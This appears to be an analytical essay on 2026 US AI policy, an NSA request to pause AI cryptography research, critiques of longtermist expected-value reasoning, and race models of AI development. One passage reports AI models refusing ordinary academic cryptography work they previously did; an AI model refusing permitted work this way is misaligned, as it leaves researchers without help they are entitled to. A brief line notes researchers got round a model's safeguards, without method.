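On AI regulation, Congress in September could not point to the vote and reasons that usually show a legislature has considered a proposal and rejected it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Speaker Mike Johnson thought the industry could regulate itself and that a moratorium would hand the lead to China, and that President Donald Trump called the fears a "hoax". On 15 September, Republican senators barely discussed AI regulation at their weekly policy lunch, and the House was about to leave for a six-week recess. Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill would be "impossible" before the midterm elections.

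That looks more like paralysis than deliberation, though Johnson's point about China deserves an answer. Both camps claimed to be in a race, and Johnson's point is also an appeal to urgency because it assumes that the United States must not lose time to a rival.

The following months looked better. The new bills were more detailed, and none of the three would override stronger state laws, as the original FRONTIER Act would have done for three years. Committees had already examined several other proposals, voters had gone to the polls, and Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January. Three months is also a short time for major legislation. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) observes that Congress now cooperates across party lines mostly in crises, citing the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws that followed the pandemic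 and the attack on the Capitol. Congress passed those laws between ten and nineteen months after the attack, so a crisis can lead to legislation without a 45-day rush.

The simplest explanation for the difference from 2001 is that the White House wanted the PATRIOT Act but not an AI law. The other big difference is that the attacks had already killed thousands, while extinction from AI was still a forecast. Insiders made what the Copenhagen School would call a securitising move, and the leaders who controlled the agenda rejected it.

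Federal power over AI grew anyway. In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, after researchers found a way round one model's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act's licensing scheme would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The White House's AI task force has also given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

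Officials imposed the June controls quickly and soon reversed them, so informal power can be corrected. But that correction depends on the same officials noticing and admitting a mistake. The PATRIOT Act at least had a public text that opponents could read, challenge in court and try to repeal. Trahan said in September that her bill would put AI safety "out in the open" instead of inside the national security apparatus. Hawley was glad the administration was doing some informal testing, but wanted more process.

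### The cryptography pause

The NSA's dealings with AI companies over encryption show how hard it is to check informal power. On 3 December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The request had been made weeks earlier, and at first neither the agency nor the companies confirmed or denied it (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

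VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that private talks had been going on since the summer. The companies told officials that they had not broken the encryption that protects the internet, but plausibly could with enough computing power. One fear was that China would steal the work. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but approves of it as sensible and proactive.

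On 5 December the two companies released a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography and had promptly told the government. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards that protect against quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They planned to move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027. They did not say whether the NSA had asked for a pause or whether they had agreed to one.

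Three days later the NSA was disputing the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) nevertheless cites a Reuters report that the NSA had already shut down this research and was proposing rules for the future. So the public did not know which encryption was weak and could not find out whether the government had stopped anyone from studying it.

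*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) distinguishes careful disclosure from slowing research. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, thinks somebody who finds a flaw in a system that people rely on should give its owners time to fix it before publishing. She also supports closer coordination with the security agencies. But she opposes slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried in public to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies.

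Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the AI companies, which quoted her argument in their statement, have an interest in continuing their research. The argument about disclosure is still sound. The argument about research is less conclusive, because a six-month pause might give banks and hospitals time to replace weak systems, even if rivals eventually made the same discoveries. Whether the pause is worth it depends on whether it slows attackers more than it slows the people who check that the replacements are safe.

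There are early signs of harm to those people. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, Grubbs (2026) reports that AI models have begun refusing to help academic colleagues with ordinary cryptography research, including work the same models would have done weeks before. Grubbs fears that the NSA could gain the control over public cryptography it has sought for half a century. These are anecdotes from the first days of the new restrictions, but academic cryptographers are also the outsiders best able to tell whether the agency has overreacted.

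Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, warned that the dominant way of thinking about existential risk might be especially open to securitisation and misuse. The cryptography episode fits their warning only partly, because specific discoveries rather than theories about extinction alarmed the NSA, and the danger was concrete enough to justify some secrecy. Security researchers often handle the conflict between secrecy and disclosure by giving a software maker a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to fix a flaw before they publish it. Neither the government nor the companies have announced a date by which they will explain what they found and what they stopped. The congressional intelligence committees could ask them in private, but those committees knew about the phone-records programme for years and let it continue.

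## How reasoning from unlimited stakes crowds out other values

Cremer and Kemp warned that ideas about existential risk were open to misuse, particularly the argument that even a tiny cut in the chance of extinction is worth more than almost anything else a person or government could achieve. The argument rests on the number of lives extinction would prevent, which could be far greater than the number of people who have ever lived. If it is right, privacy, elections and the relief of poverty matter mainly for how they affect survival. This is totalising reasoning, in which one goal outweighs or absorbs every other consideration. It doesn't depend on fear or hurry, so an official could accept it calmly even about a danger centuries away.

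### The arithmetic

The argument uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of 100 lives, so someone who maximises expected value prefers it to saving 90 people for certain.

Bostrom applied this reasoning to the whole future in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He estimated that there could be 10^54 lives if our descendants settled other star systems and ran conscious minds on computers. Even giving that estimate only a 1% chance of being right, he concluded that cutting existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives.

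```
expected future lives = 0.01 × 10^54           = 10^52
cut in risk           = 10^-9 × 10^-9 × 10^-2  = 10^-20
expected lives gained = 10^52 × 10^-20         = 10^32
```

A hundred billion times a billion is 10^20, so on the figures as Cremer and Kemp quote them, the answer is a trillion times larger than the one Bostrom gave. An error of that size doesn't change his conclusion, so more careful estimates of the future population won't change it either.

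The argument also works with much smaller numbers. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), the philosopher Émile P. Torres quotes a calculation by Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill. Both are longtermists, meaning they regard improving the far future as a key moral priority. They find that if "only" 10^14 lives are to come, lowering the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives.

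People can reject the argument at several points. It assumes that a happy life that never begins is as great a loss as an existing person's life. Many philosophers disagree. Cremer and Kemp cite Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering it would cause, not because billions of people would never be born. They also cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results.

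The argument also assumes that people can tell which actions lower the risk, and by how much. Longtermists often name AI as the largest existential risk of this century. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that if the case for that risk is weaker than they think, poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more important. Revising one uncertain probability can therefore change the whole order of priorities.

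### The wizard and the wallet

Philosophers call a decision rule "fanatical" if it ranks any chance of a prize, however small, above a certain, modest good as long as the prize is large enough. The term describes the rule, not the temperament of the person who follows it. The best-known illustration is Pascal's mugging, named by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the version Cremer and Kemp recount, a stranger claims to be a wizard and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying, but the prize is so large that even a tiny chance of getting it gives handing over the wallet the higher expected value.

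*Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) suggests that before acting on a claim like this, we should be confident that its probability is above some definite level and that we have not exaggerated the stakes. We should also look for rival hypotheses whose stakes, multiplied by their probability, are about as large. Pascal would fail this last check because, for all he knows, the stranger is testing people and will reward those who refuse. He has no evidence for one story over the other, so he may as well keep his wallet.

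Longtermists usually reply that the risks they worry about aren't tiny, and that a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe would deserve attention on any view. Cremer and Kemp answer that this reply avoids the problem only for AI, and only if the estimate is sound. The reply doesn't cover a danger with a probability of one in a trillion. Cremer and Kemp would set a threshold of plausibility below which people may ignore a risk. Any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary, but most people already apply one to implausible dangers, such as wizards.

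Some small probabilities are worth acting on, so not every appeal to one is a Pascal's mugging. A single vote has a tiny chance of deciding an election, but voting is still reasonable because people know how elections work and roughly where that chance comes from. Likewise, a researcher who makes one laboratory safer may reduce the risk of a pandemic very little, but through steps that others can check. The reasoning fails when the only support for a small probability is that nobody can rule it out.

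### What Bostrom recommends and what he only explores

Critics who think reasoning from unlimited stakes can lead from choosing charities to suspending civil liberties usually cite Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey (harmful to some degree). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were a grey ball because building one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom asks us to imagine that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, in which case somebody would have destroyed a city and others would have done the same.

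Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing terrible crimes, and the world can't reliably solve problems that need every state to cooperate. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

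Bostrom describes one possible protection in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software watches the recordings and passes anything suspicious to "freedom officers", who can send police or a drone. He calculates that if the system cost $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1% of world GDP. He also mentions jailing people in advance when unreliable indicators put their chance of trying to destroy a city above 1%. He predicts that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

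The argument creates urgency because the surveillance system would take many years to set up, whereas a blogger might explain how to misuse a new scientific result within days of its publication. A state that wanted this protection would therefore need to have it ready before anyone knew what the danger was. Bostrom acknowledges that a system on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which is a risk even if nobody intends to activate it. He also suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a crisis.

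His recommendations are much milder. He concludes that the possibility of a black ball is a pro tanto reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. The strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, which he regards as an open question. He doesn't judge whether stronger surveillance and governance would be justified overall. He suggests starting with partial measures, such as tracking dangerous biological materials and checking the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories.

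Cremer and Kemp overstate Bostrom's position when they call mass surveillance his "preferred solution". *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an online essay against Bostrom's proposal, does the same. A reader objected that it treated the proposal as a plan that would fix everything, and the essayist accepted the criticism.

Cremer and Kemp make a stronger case about how other people might use Bostrom's paper. It appeared in a policy journal, with a box summarising its "policy implications". The box includes the claim that a general defence against such inventions would need real-time worldwide surveillance. It also lists targeted measures against biological risks, but omits that Bostrom reached no overall verdict. A minister who wanted more surveillance could therefore mislead parliament even by quoting the box accurately.

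The paper also makes its case for the freedom tag without astronomical numbers, so someone who rejects every claim about the value of unborn people still has to answer it. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. He set the threshold below extinction because he thinks even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent destruction on that scale.

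### When the remedy is also a risk

Cremer and Kemp trace the danger to what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines the longtermist argument with a hope that technology will turn humans into something better. One of Bostrom's definitions of existential risk includes a failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. Under that definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology would be an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would be. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree, and think that definitions like this present a moral choice as a technical term.

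Cremer and Kemp also think the approach leaves its supporters with few options besides surveillance, because they believe most of the danger comes from new technology but regard giving up technological progress as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp would consider bans and moratoriums instead. They cite the 1976 treaty against using weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed further research. That was a fairly easy case, because it is hard to change the weather over another country in secret. A ban on something that people could make at home might require the surveillance that Cremer and Kemp oppose.

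Cremer and Kemp's more important point is about response risk, the harm that a remedy itself can cause. The IPCC already counts responses among the factors that determine the size of a risk. If the world used solar geoengineering to hold temperatures down and a war then destroyed the equipment, the masked warming would arrive very quickly. With surveillance, the comparable harm would be a dictatorship that nobody could remove. Cremer and Kemp add that armies, technology firms and powerful states create most of the dangers and would also run the surveillance.

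Counting the risks that a protective measure creates can reverse the result of an expected-value calculation. Suppose a surveillance programme cuts the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points but raises the chance of a permanent despotism by 0.2 points. If such a despotism is 60% as bad as extinction, the added risk is equivalent to a 0.12-point increase in the chance of extinction, which outweighs the 0.1-point reduction.

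```
gain = 0.001 × V        = 0.0010 V
loss = 0.002 × 0.6 × V  = 0.0012 V
```

The programme does more harm than good, because the loss of 0.12 percentage points of V exceeds the gain of 0.10. This holds whether V is a billion lives or 10^54, since V appears on both sides and cancels out. The answer therefore depends entirely on the other three numbers, not on the size of the future, which was supposed to settle the question. Small changes in those three numbers reverse the answer.

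| Cut in extinction risk (points) | Added risk of despotism (points) | How bad despotism is | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 60% | -0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 40% | +0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 60% | +0.01 |
| 0.15 | 0.20 | 60% | +0.03 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 60% | -0.08 |

Nobody can estimate the chance of a permanent despotism to within 0.05 percentage points. The officials who would run the programme are also likely to supply many of the estimates, and they will probably think they are unlikely to become despots.

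This is consistent with the longtermist argument. A permanent despotism would count as an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, so anyone who applies the argument consistently has to include it. Enormous stakes are as much a reason to fear the response as the danger, and it is a mistake to multiply only one of them by 10^54.

V cancels only because the despotism in this example is permanent. It is a case of lock-in, meaning that it can no longer be changed, or only with extreme difficulty. Suppose instead that the regime kills 100 million people and falls after fifty years. With Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 10^14 future lives, cutting extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points saves 10^11 lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as the regime kills. A follower of the argument would have to approve the programme even if the killing were certain. The reasoning depends heavily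 on whether people can undo a harm, and gives hardly any weight to what they suffer before they do.

### Could it excuse an atrocity?

The philosopher Peter Singer has warned that this outlook could seem to justify almost any action that someone believes will improve our chance of surviving to spread beyond Earth. Cremer and Kemp report his warning and share it. As a utilitarian, Singer accepts much of the moral theory behind the argument, so his concern is hard to dismiss as a misunderstanding.

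Torres goes further and thinks the longtermist outlook contains "all the ingredients necessary for a genocidal catastrophe". Bostrom had written that disasters such as the Black Death and the world wars were tragic for those affected but "mere ripples" in the larger history of life. Torres thinks such language gives longtermists a "moral excuse" to dismiss or minimise future atrocities. Torres also quotes Bostrom's remark that reducing existential risk should be priority number one, two, three and four, but omits the opening words, which limit the remark to standard utilitarians.

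Reasoning from unlimited stakes crowds out other values partly because of its premises. If unborn lives count as much as existing ones, tiny probabilities count at full weight, and no act is off limits, then it would be right to kill a million people to cut extinction risk by slightly more than a millionth of a percentage point. That conclusion is a good reason to doubt at least one of the premises, and the objection doesn't depend on suspecting anyone's character.

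To justify a real atrocity, a person would also have to believe that it would lower the risk on balance. That belief would nearly always be false, because mass killing tends to bring war, revenge and rulers whom nobody can remove. The critics' fear that people will believe it anyway is a prediction about behaviour, which needs a different kind of evidence.

Torres offers little evidence. The article reports that some critics felt intimidated and that three colleagues withdrew from joint work under pressure from longtermists. If that is accurate, it suggests the community handles criticism badly, which is very far from genocide.

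History gives the prediction more support. Cremer and Kemp observe that Marx never meant communism to justify brutal dictatorship, but Stalin easily used it that way. Fanatics in the everyday sense, such as Nazis or Stalinists, are certain they are right, divide humanity into good and evil people, and are willing to use any means against the evil ones. The argument from astronomical stakes provides a motive for using any means, but it lacks the other two elements because it starts from uncertainty and counts everybody's life equally. A follower could acquire them by forgetting that the probabilities were guesses and coming to see opponents as a threat to trillions of lives.

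People can also reason this way without thinking about the far future. In 1965 and 1966 the Indonesian army and its allies killed at least half a million people in the name of stopping communism. The United States government encouraged them, and many American officials at the time saw communism as a threat to the survival of the free world. Open societies therefore can't assume that only their enemies reason this way.

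Cremer and Kemp want citizens to act as a safeguard. They think ordinary people are extremely unlikely to agree to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a distant utopia. They are surely right, but Bostrom's prediction about the ruined cities is also plausible. Voters may give up a great deal when they fear for their own lives, even if they would give up almost nothing for people in the year one million. The surveys from the first year of COVID-19, in which more than half of respondents would have suspended democratic procedures, fit that pattern. The public is probably a good defence against totalising reasoning about the far future, but a weaker one when the danger feels close.

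### Ways to limit the argument

One way to stop the argument from reaching terrible conclusions is to accept moral side constraints, which are rules against acts such as killing innocent people, whatever good might result. Many longtermists accept some. Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) did much to popularise concern about existential risk, tells readers not to be fanatical about it. But most people also think that constraints can be broken when enough lives are at stake, and with 10^54 possible lives there will always be enough. A constraint can withstand this argument only if it is absolute or if the only lives that can override it are those of people who exist or will exist anyway. Constraints also do little to prevent neglect, since a government that is forbidden to kill the poor for the sake of the future could still spend its aid budget on bunkers.

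Moral uncertainty is another reason for restraint. Someone unsure whether unborn lives count in full could weigh several moral theories by how likely each is to be right. Cremer and Kemp point out that total utilitarianism tends to dominate this calculation anyway, because it assigns such large numbers. Giving it only a 1% chance of being right would still leave 10^30 of the 10^32 lives in Bostrom's example. Philosophers have proposed an imaginary parliament instead, in which each theory gets seats in proportion to its credibility. Delegates for a theory with 1% of the seats could bargain for what matters most under that theory, but they couldn't outvote everyone else by claiming larger stakes.

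Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the more practical case in a 2022 essay that people who maximise one thing tend to damage whatever they have left out, especially when they are wrong about what matters. He thought the effective altruism movement avoided the worst of this because most of its members relied on moderation and ordinary decency rather than taking the idea to its limit. His explanation is less reassuring about strangers who read the argument for maximising and take it literally than about the people he knew.

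Some longtermists also object to this reasoning. Under Bostrom's Maxipok rule, altruists who care equally about all times should make reducing existential risk their sole priority. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that this would make sense if nearly all likely futures were either extremely good or nearly worthless. If many futures fall in between, people can improve the long run in other ways, and focusing only on survival can lead to harmful decisions. On that view, it matters a great deal whether a surviving society is free.

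In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should not reason from unlimited stakes at all. They say this reasoning "overshoots", because a government that followed it would demand extreme sacrifices from living people in return for minuscule cuts in risk. Voters would not accept that, so democratic governments can't use it as a guide. But they think ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts only the interests of people alive now, already justifies far more prevention than governments fund.

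Shulman and Thornley start from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 - (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. Spread evenly, that is 1.85% per decade. They count only events that would kill at least 5 billion people out of fewer than 9 billion, so a person's chance of dying in one is at least five-ninths of 1.85%. After allowing for people who will die of something else first, they put an American's risk at about 1% per decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

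American agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At $10 million, a programme that lowered each person's risk of death from 1% to 0.99% would be worth $1,000 per person, or about $340 billion for the whole country, counting only people already born.

Cremer and Kemp doubt that Ord's method justifies how scientific his numerical estimates look, and Shulman and Thornley admit that their figures for AI are the most speculative. But the conclusion of this calculation, unlike Bostrom's, depends on the estimates. If the true risk were a hundred times smaller, the programme would probably be worth about a hundredth as much, and a government might reasonably spend the money on roads instead.

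Counting only living people also limits the stakes. A chance of one in a billion billion of saving all 8 billion of us is worth far less than a single life, so it doesn't justify giving the wizard the wallet. Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy that counts only living people would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. They would fund projects that mainly help later generations, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild, only as far as the public is willing to pay for them.

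Discounting the future, as economists usually do, limits the stakes less completely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who gives less weight to benefits the later they come. Even when the long-run risk of extinction "would seem to be almost negligible", the planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove it, especially when the discount rate is low and AI makes the economy grow fast. In those cases a large future again dominates the decision, although it is far smaller than the one Bostrom considers.

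Cost-benefit analysis works well for vaccines and laboratory inspections, where the costs are mostly money, but it works badly for freedom tags, because there is no agreed monetary value for living under constant observation. A 1% chance of an event that kills 5 billion people amounts to 50 million expected deaths, which would seem to outweigh almost any loss of liberty. So a government would still need firm limits on what it may do to people, even if its estimates were good and it ignored the far future.

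### Determinism on every side

People who warn of extinction present one choice as deciding everything, and so do others in the AI debate. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares texts from three camps. A statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international "off switch" for AI development, represents those who warn of extinction. The investor Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* represents those who want AI to advance as fast as possible. A statement by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents scholars who focus on present harms such as surveillance and discrimination.

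Oldenburg and Papyshev found that all three texts treat the future as largely fixed unless people adopt the remedy each text proposes. MIRI expects disaster without a global halt. Andreessen expects abundance if regulators don't interfere, and DAIR expects technology to deepen existing injustice unless communities take control of it. Oldenburg and Papyshev think each story narrows the range of policies that governments consider.

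One text per camp is little evidence for that claim, and their definition of determinism is broad. "This will happen unless we act" is a conditional forecast, and it can be true. A doctor who says an infection will spread without antibiotics is not a determinist. Their finding about the remedies is more persuasive, because each text offers only one, with little discussion of partial measures or the possibility that the remedy would do harm.

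Andreessen's manifesto also reasons from unlimited stakes. It describes deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented as "a form of murder". If so, people who ask for a six-month safety review are accomplices, and the benefits of the review can no longer be weighed against the harm of delay.

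## How fear of a catastrophe can help to cause it

Surveillance meant to prevent a catastrophe could end in despotism, which is a different danger. Fear can also bring about the event people are afraid of. The American sociologist Robert Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy in a 1948 essay. In his example, a sound bank has lent out most of its deposits, as banks do, and a rumour spreads that it is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, the bank can't call in its loans fast enough to pay them all, and it fails.

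Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at first but causes the behaviour that makes it true. If the bank in his example had already been insolvent, the depositors would have been right. Merton thought wars could start in a similar way. Two governments expect a war, each arms to defend itself, and each sees the other's weapons as confirmation.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

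Merton also described the opposite, a prophecy that doesn't come true because people act on it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments agreed to limit the gases in 1987, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

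The year 2000 computer problem is the other standard example. Many programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 very little went wrong.

The ozone case provides unusually good evidence that people prevented the harm by heeding the warning. Chemists know how chlorine destroys ozone, and they measured chlorine in the upper atmosphere rising until the 1990s and falling after countries cut production of the gases that release it. An accidental test began in about 2012, when emissions of one banned gas rose again, largely from eastern China, and its concentration fell more slowly than expected. After scientists exposed this in 2018, emissions dropped and the concentration began falling faster again.

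The year 2000 computer problem is harder to judge. Programmers found many faults before 2000, and some they missed did harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield, for example, miscalculated pregnant women's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But Italy and Russia, which prepared late and spent much less, also had few serious failures. They may have depended less on old software, and they could use repairs that others had already paid for. The work probably prevented damage, and some of the money was probably wasted.

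To identify a self-fulfilling prophecy, we would need to know whether the danger existed before people reacted to it, and what happened where they reacted less. Researchers can make these comparisons for bank runs because there have been many of them. Arms races between great powers are rare, so much of the argument about them relies on models.

### Two developers in a hurry

Suppose two developers are building the same powerful technology, and each can either be careful or hurry. The chance of a catastrophe is 5% if both are careful, 20% if only one hurries, and 30% if both hurry. If only one hurries, it wins the race. Otherwise, each has an even chance of winning.

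A developer values its own victory at 1, a catastrophe at 0 and its rival's victory at 1 - e. The letter e stands for enmity. At 0 the developer doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a catastrophe. One developer's expected value is then:

```
both careful                     0.95 × (1 - e/2)
it hurries, rival is careful     0.80
it is careful, rival hurries     0.80 × (1 - e)
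both hurry                       0.70 × (1 - e/2)
```

Against a careful rival, hurrying is better if 0.80 is more than 0.95 × (1 - e/2), which is true when e is above 0.316. Against a hurrying rival, it is better if 0.70 × (1 - e/2) is more than 0.80 × (1 - e), which is true when e is above 0.222. So once e exceeds about 0.32, hurrying is best whatever the rival does. These are the values when e is 0.5:

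| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 0.7125 | 0.40 |
| Developer hurries | 0.80 | 0.525 |

Both developers hurry, and each gets a payoff of 0.525 instead of the 0.7125 they could have had. Their hurrying makes a catastrophe six times as likely, although neither wanted that.

At this level of enmity, a developer will hurry whatever it believes about its rival's plans. Its beliefs matter when e is between 0.22 and 0.32. At 0.3, being careful is slightly better against a careful rival (0.8075 versus 0.80), but hurrying is better against a hurrying one (0.595 versus 0.56). A developer should therefore hurry if it sees more than about an 18% chance that its rival will. If both developers hear a false rumour that the other is hurrying, both will hurry and make the rumour true, as in Merton's bank run.

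People can also raise e by persuading a developer that its rival's victory would be a disaster. When e reaches 1, two careful developers expect only 0.475 each, so either would gain by hurrying even if that carried a 50% chance of catastrophe. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* calls such a situation the "suicide region" and places the United States and China in it. In its account, both governments know that advanced AI is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. The example shows that this greater fear would be enough to cause a race, but showing that either government has it takes other evidence.

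### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a fuller model in which any number of teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. When μ is high, capability matters much more to winning than taking risks does.

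All teams have the same enmity e towards each other, and each maximises its own expected value. Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know, but safety can never go above 1.

```
no team knows any capability          safety = μ / (e × n)
each team knows only its own, x       safety = x / (e × n - e + 1)
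every team knows every capability     leader's safety = lead / e
```

The last formula follows from the runner-up's choice. Suppose the leader's safety is s and its lead in capability is Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s - Δ, so winning is worth at most s - Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 - e). These two values are equal when Δ = e × s, so Δ/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. If the two are almost equal in capability, the leader takes hardly any precautions.

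The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | μ | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Knowing rivals' capabilities as well as their own usually adds to the danger, but in the last row, where skill and enmity both matter less, it makes teams safer than knowing only their own. Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and having fewer teams usually does too. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest merging projects and building trust between them.

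The result about information is a problem for people who want AI companies to disclose their progress. But the teams in the model can't make agreements or inspect each other, and enabling these is among the main reasons for disclosure. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy makes trust harder to build. The teams in the model all know how much risk they are taking, whereas real developers disagree about the risk, and the most optimistic may cut corners without thinking it is dangerous.

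### The race against a German bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and hinting that Germany was working on them. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that a bomb would need far less uranium than people had thought. They argued that the only effective defence against a German bomb would be the threat to use a similar one. Fear of a German bomb helped to launch the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

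By 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and German scientists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. In November 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little Germany had done. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards because its original purpose was gone. Almost everyone else stayed, and in August 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

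Fear of a nuclear-armed Germany helped to give the United States a different nuclear-armed enemy, the Soviet Union. This wasn't quite a self-fulfilling prophecy, since Germany never got the bomb. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb, and urged Stalin to start a programme. Soviet spies later passed on the American design, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949.

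Nobody can say what would have happened without the fear. German chemists had published the discovery of fission in early 1939, and physicists in several countries saw that it might make a bomb possible, so somebody would probably have built one eventually. A peacetime government might have waited years before paying for one. That delay could have allowed an agreement on international control, or it could have meant that the first bombs appeared in a war where both sides had them.

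Starting the Manhattan Project was reasonable given what people knew at the time, because losing the race for an atomic bomb to Hitler would have been terrible. The events of late 1944 are better evidence that urgency damages correctability. By then the original reason for the hurry was gone, but the project had money, momentum and another enemy, and the hurry continued.

### Striking before the rival is ready

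A state that fears a rival will overtake it may also start a war while it is still ahead. After 1945, some prominent people in the West thought a nuclear war with the Soviet Union was likely once both sides had the bomb, and that it would be better to confront the Soviet Union sooner. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, wanted the West to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of them. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the US navy secretary, suggested in a speech that Americans should become "aggressors for peace". President Truman's administration disowned the speech, and a major policy review had already rejected preventive war that spring.

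A preventive war against the Soviet Union would have caused the kind of disaster its supporters feared, though probably a smaller one if it had been fought before the Soviets had nuclear bombs. Instead, the United States and the Soviet Union spent four decades as armed rivals without fighting a nuclear war. That is evidence against the view that such a war was inevitable, but it doesn't show that the chance was small. A 20% chance of war would still have left an 80% chance of peace, and the Cuban missile crisis nearly led to nuclear war.

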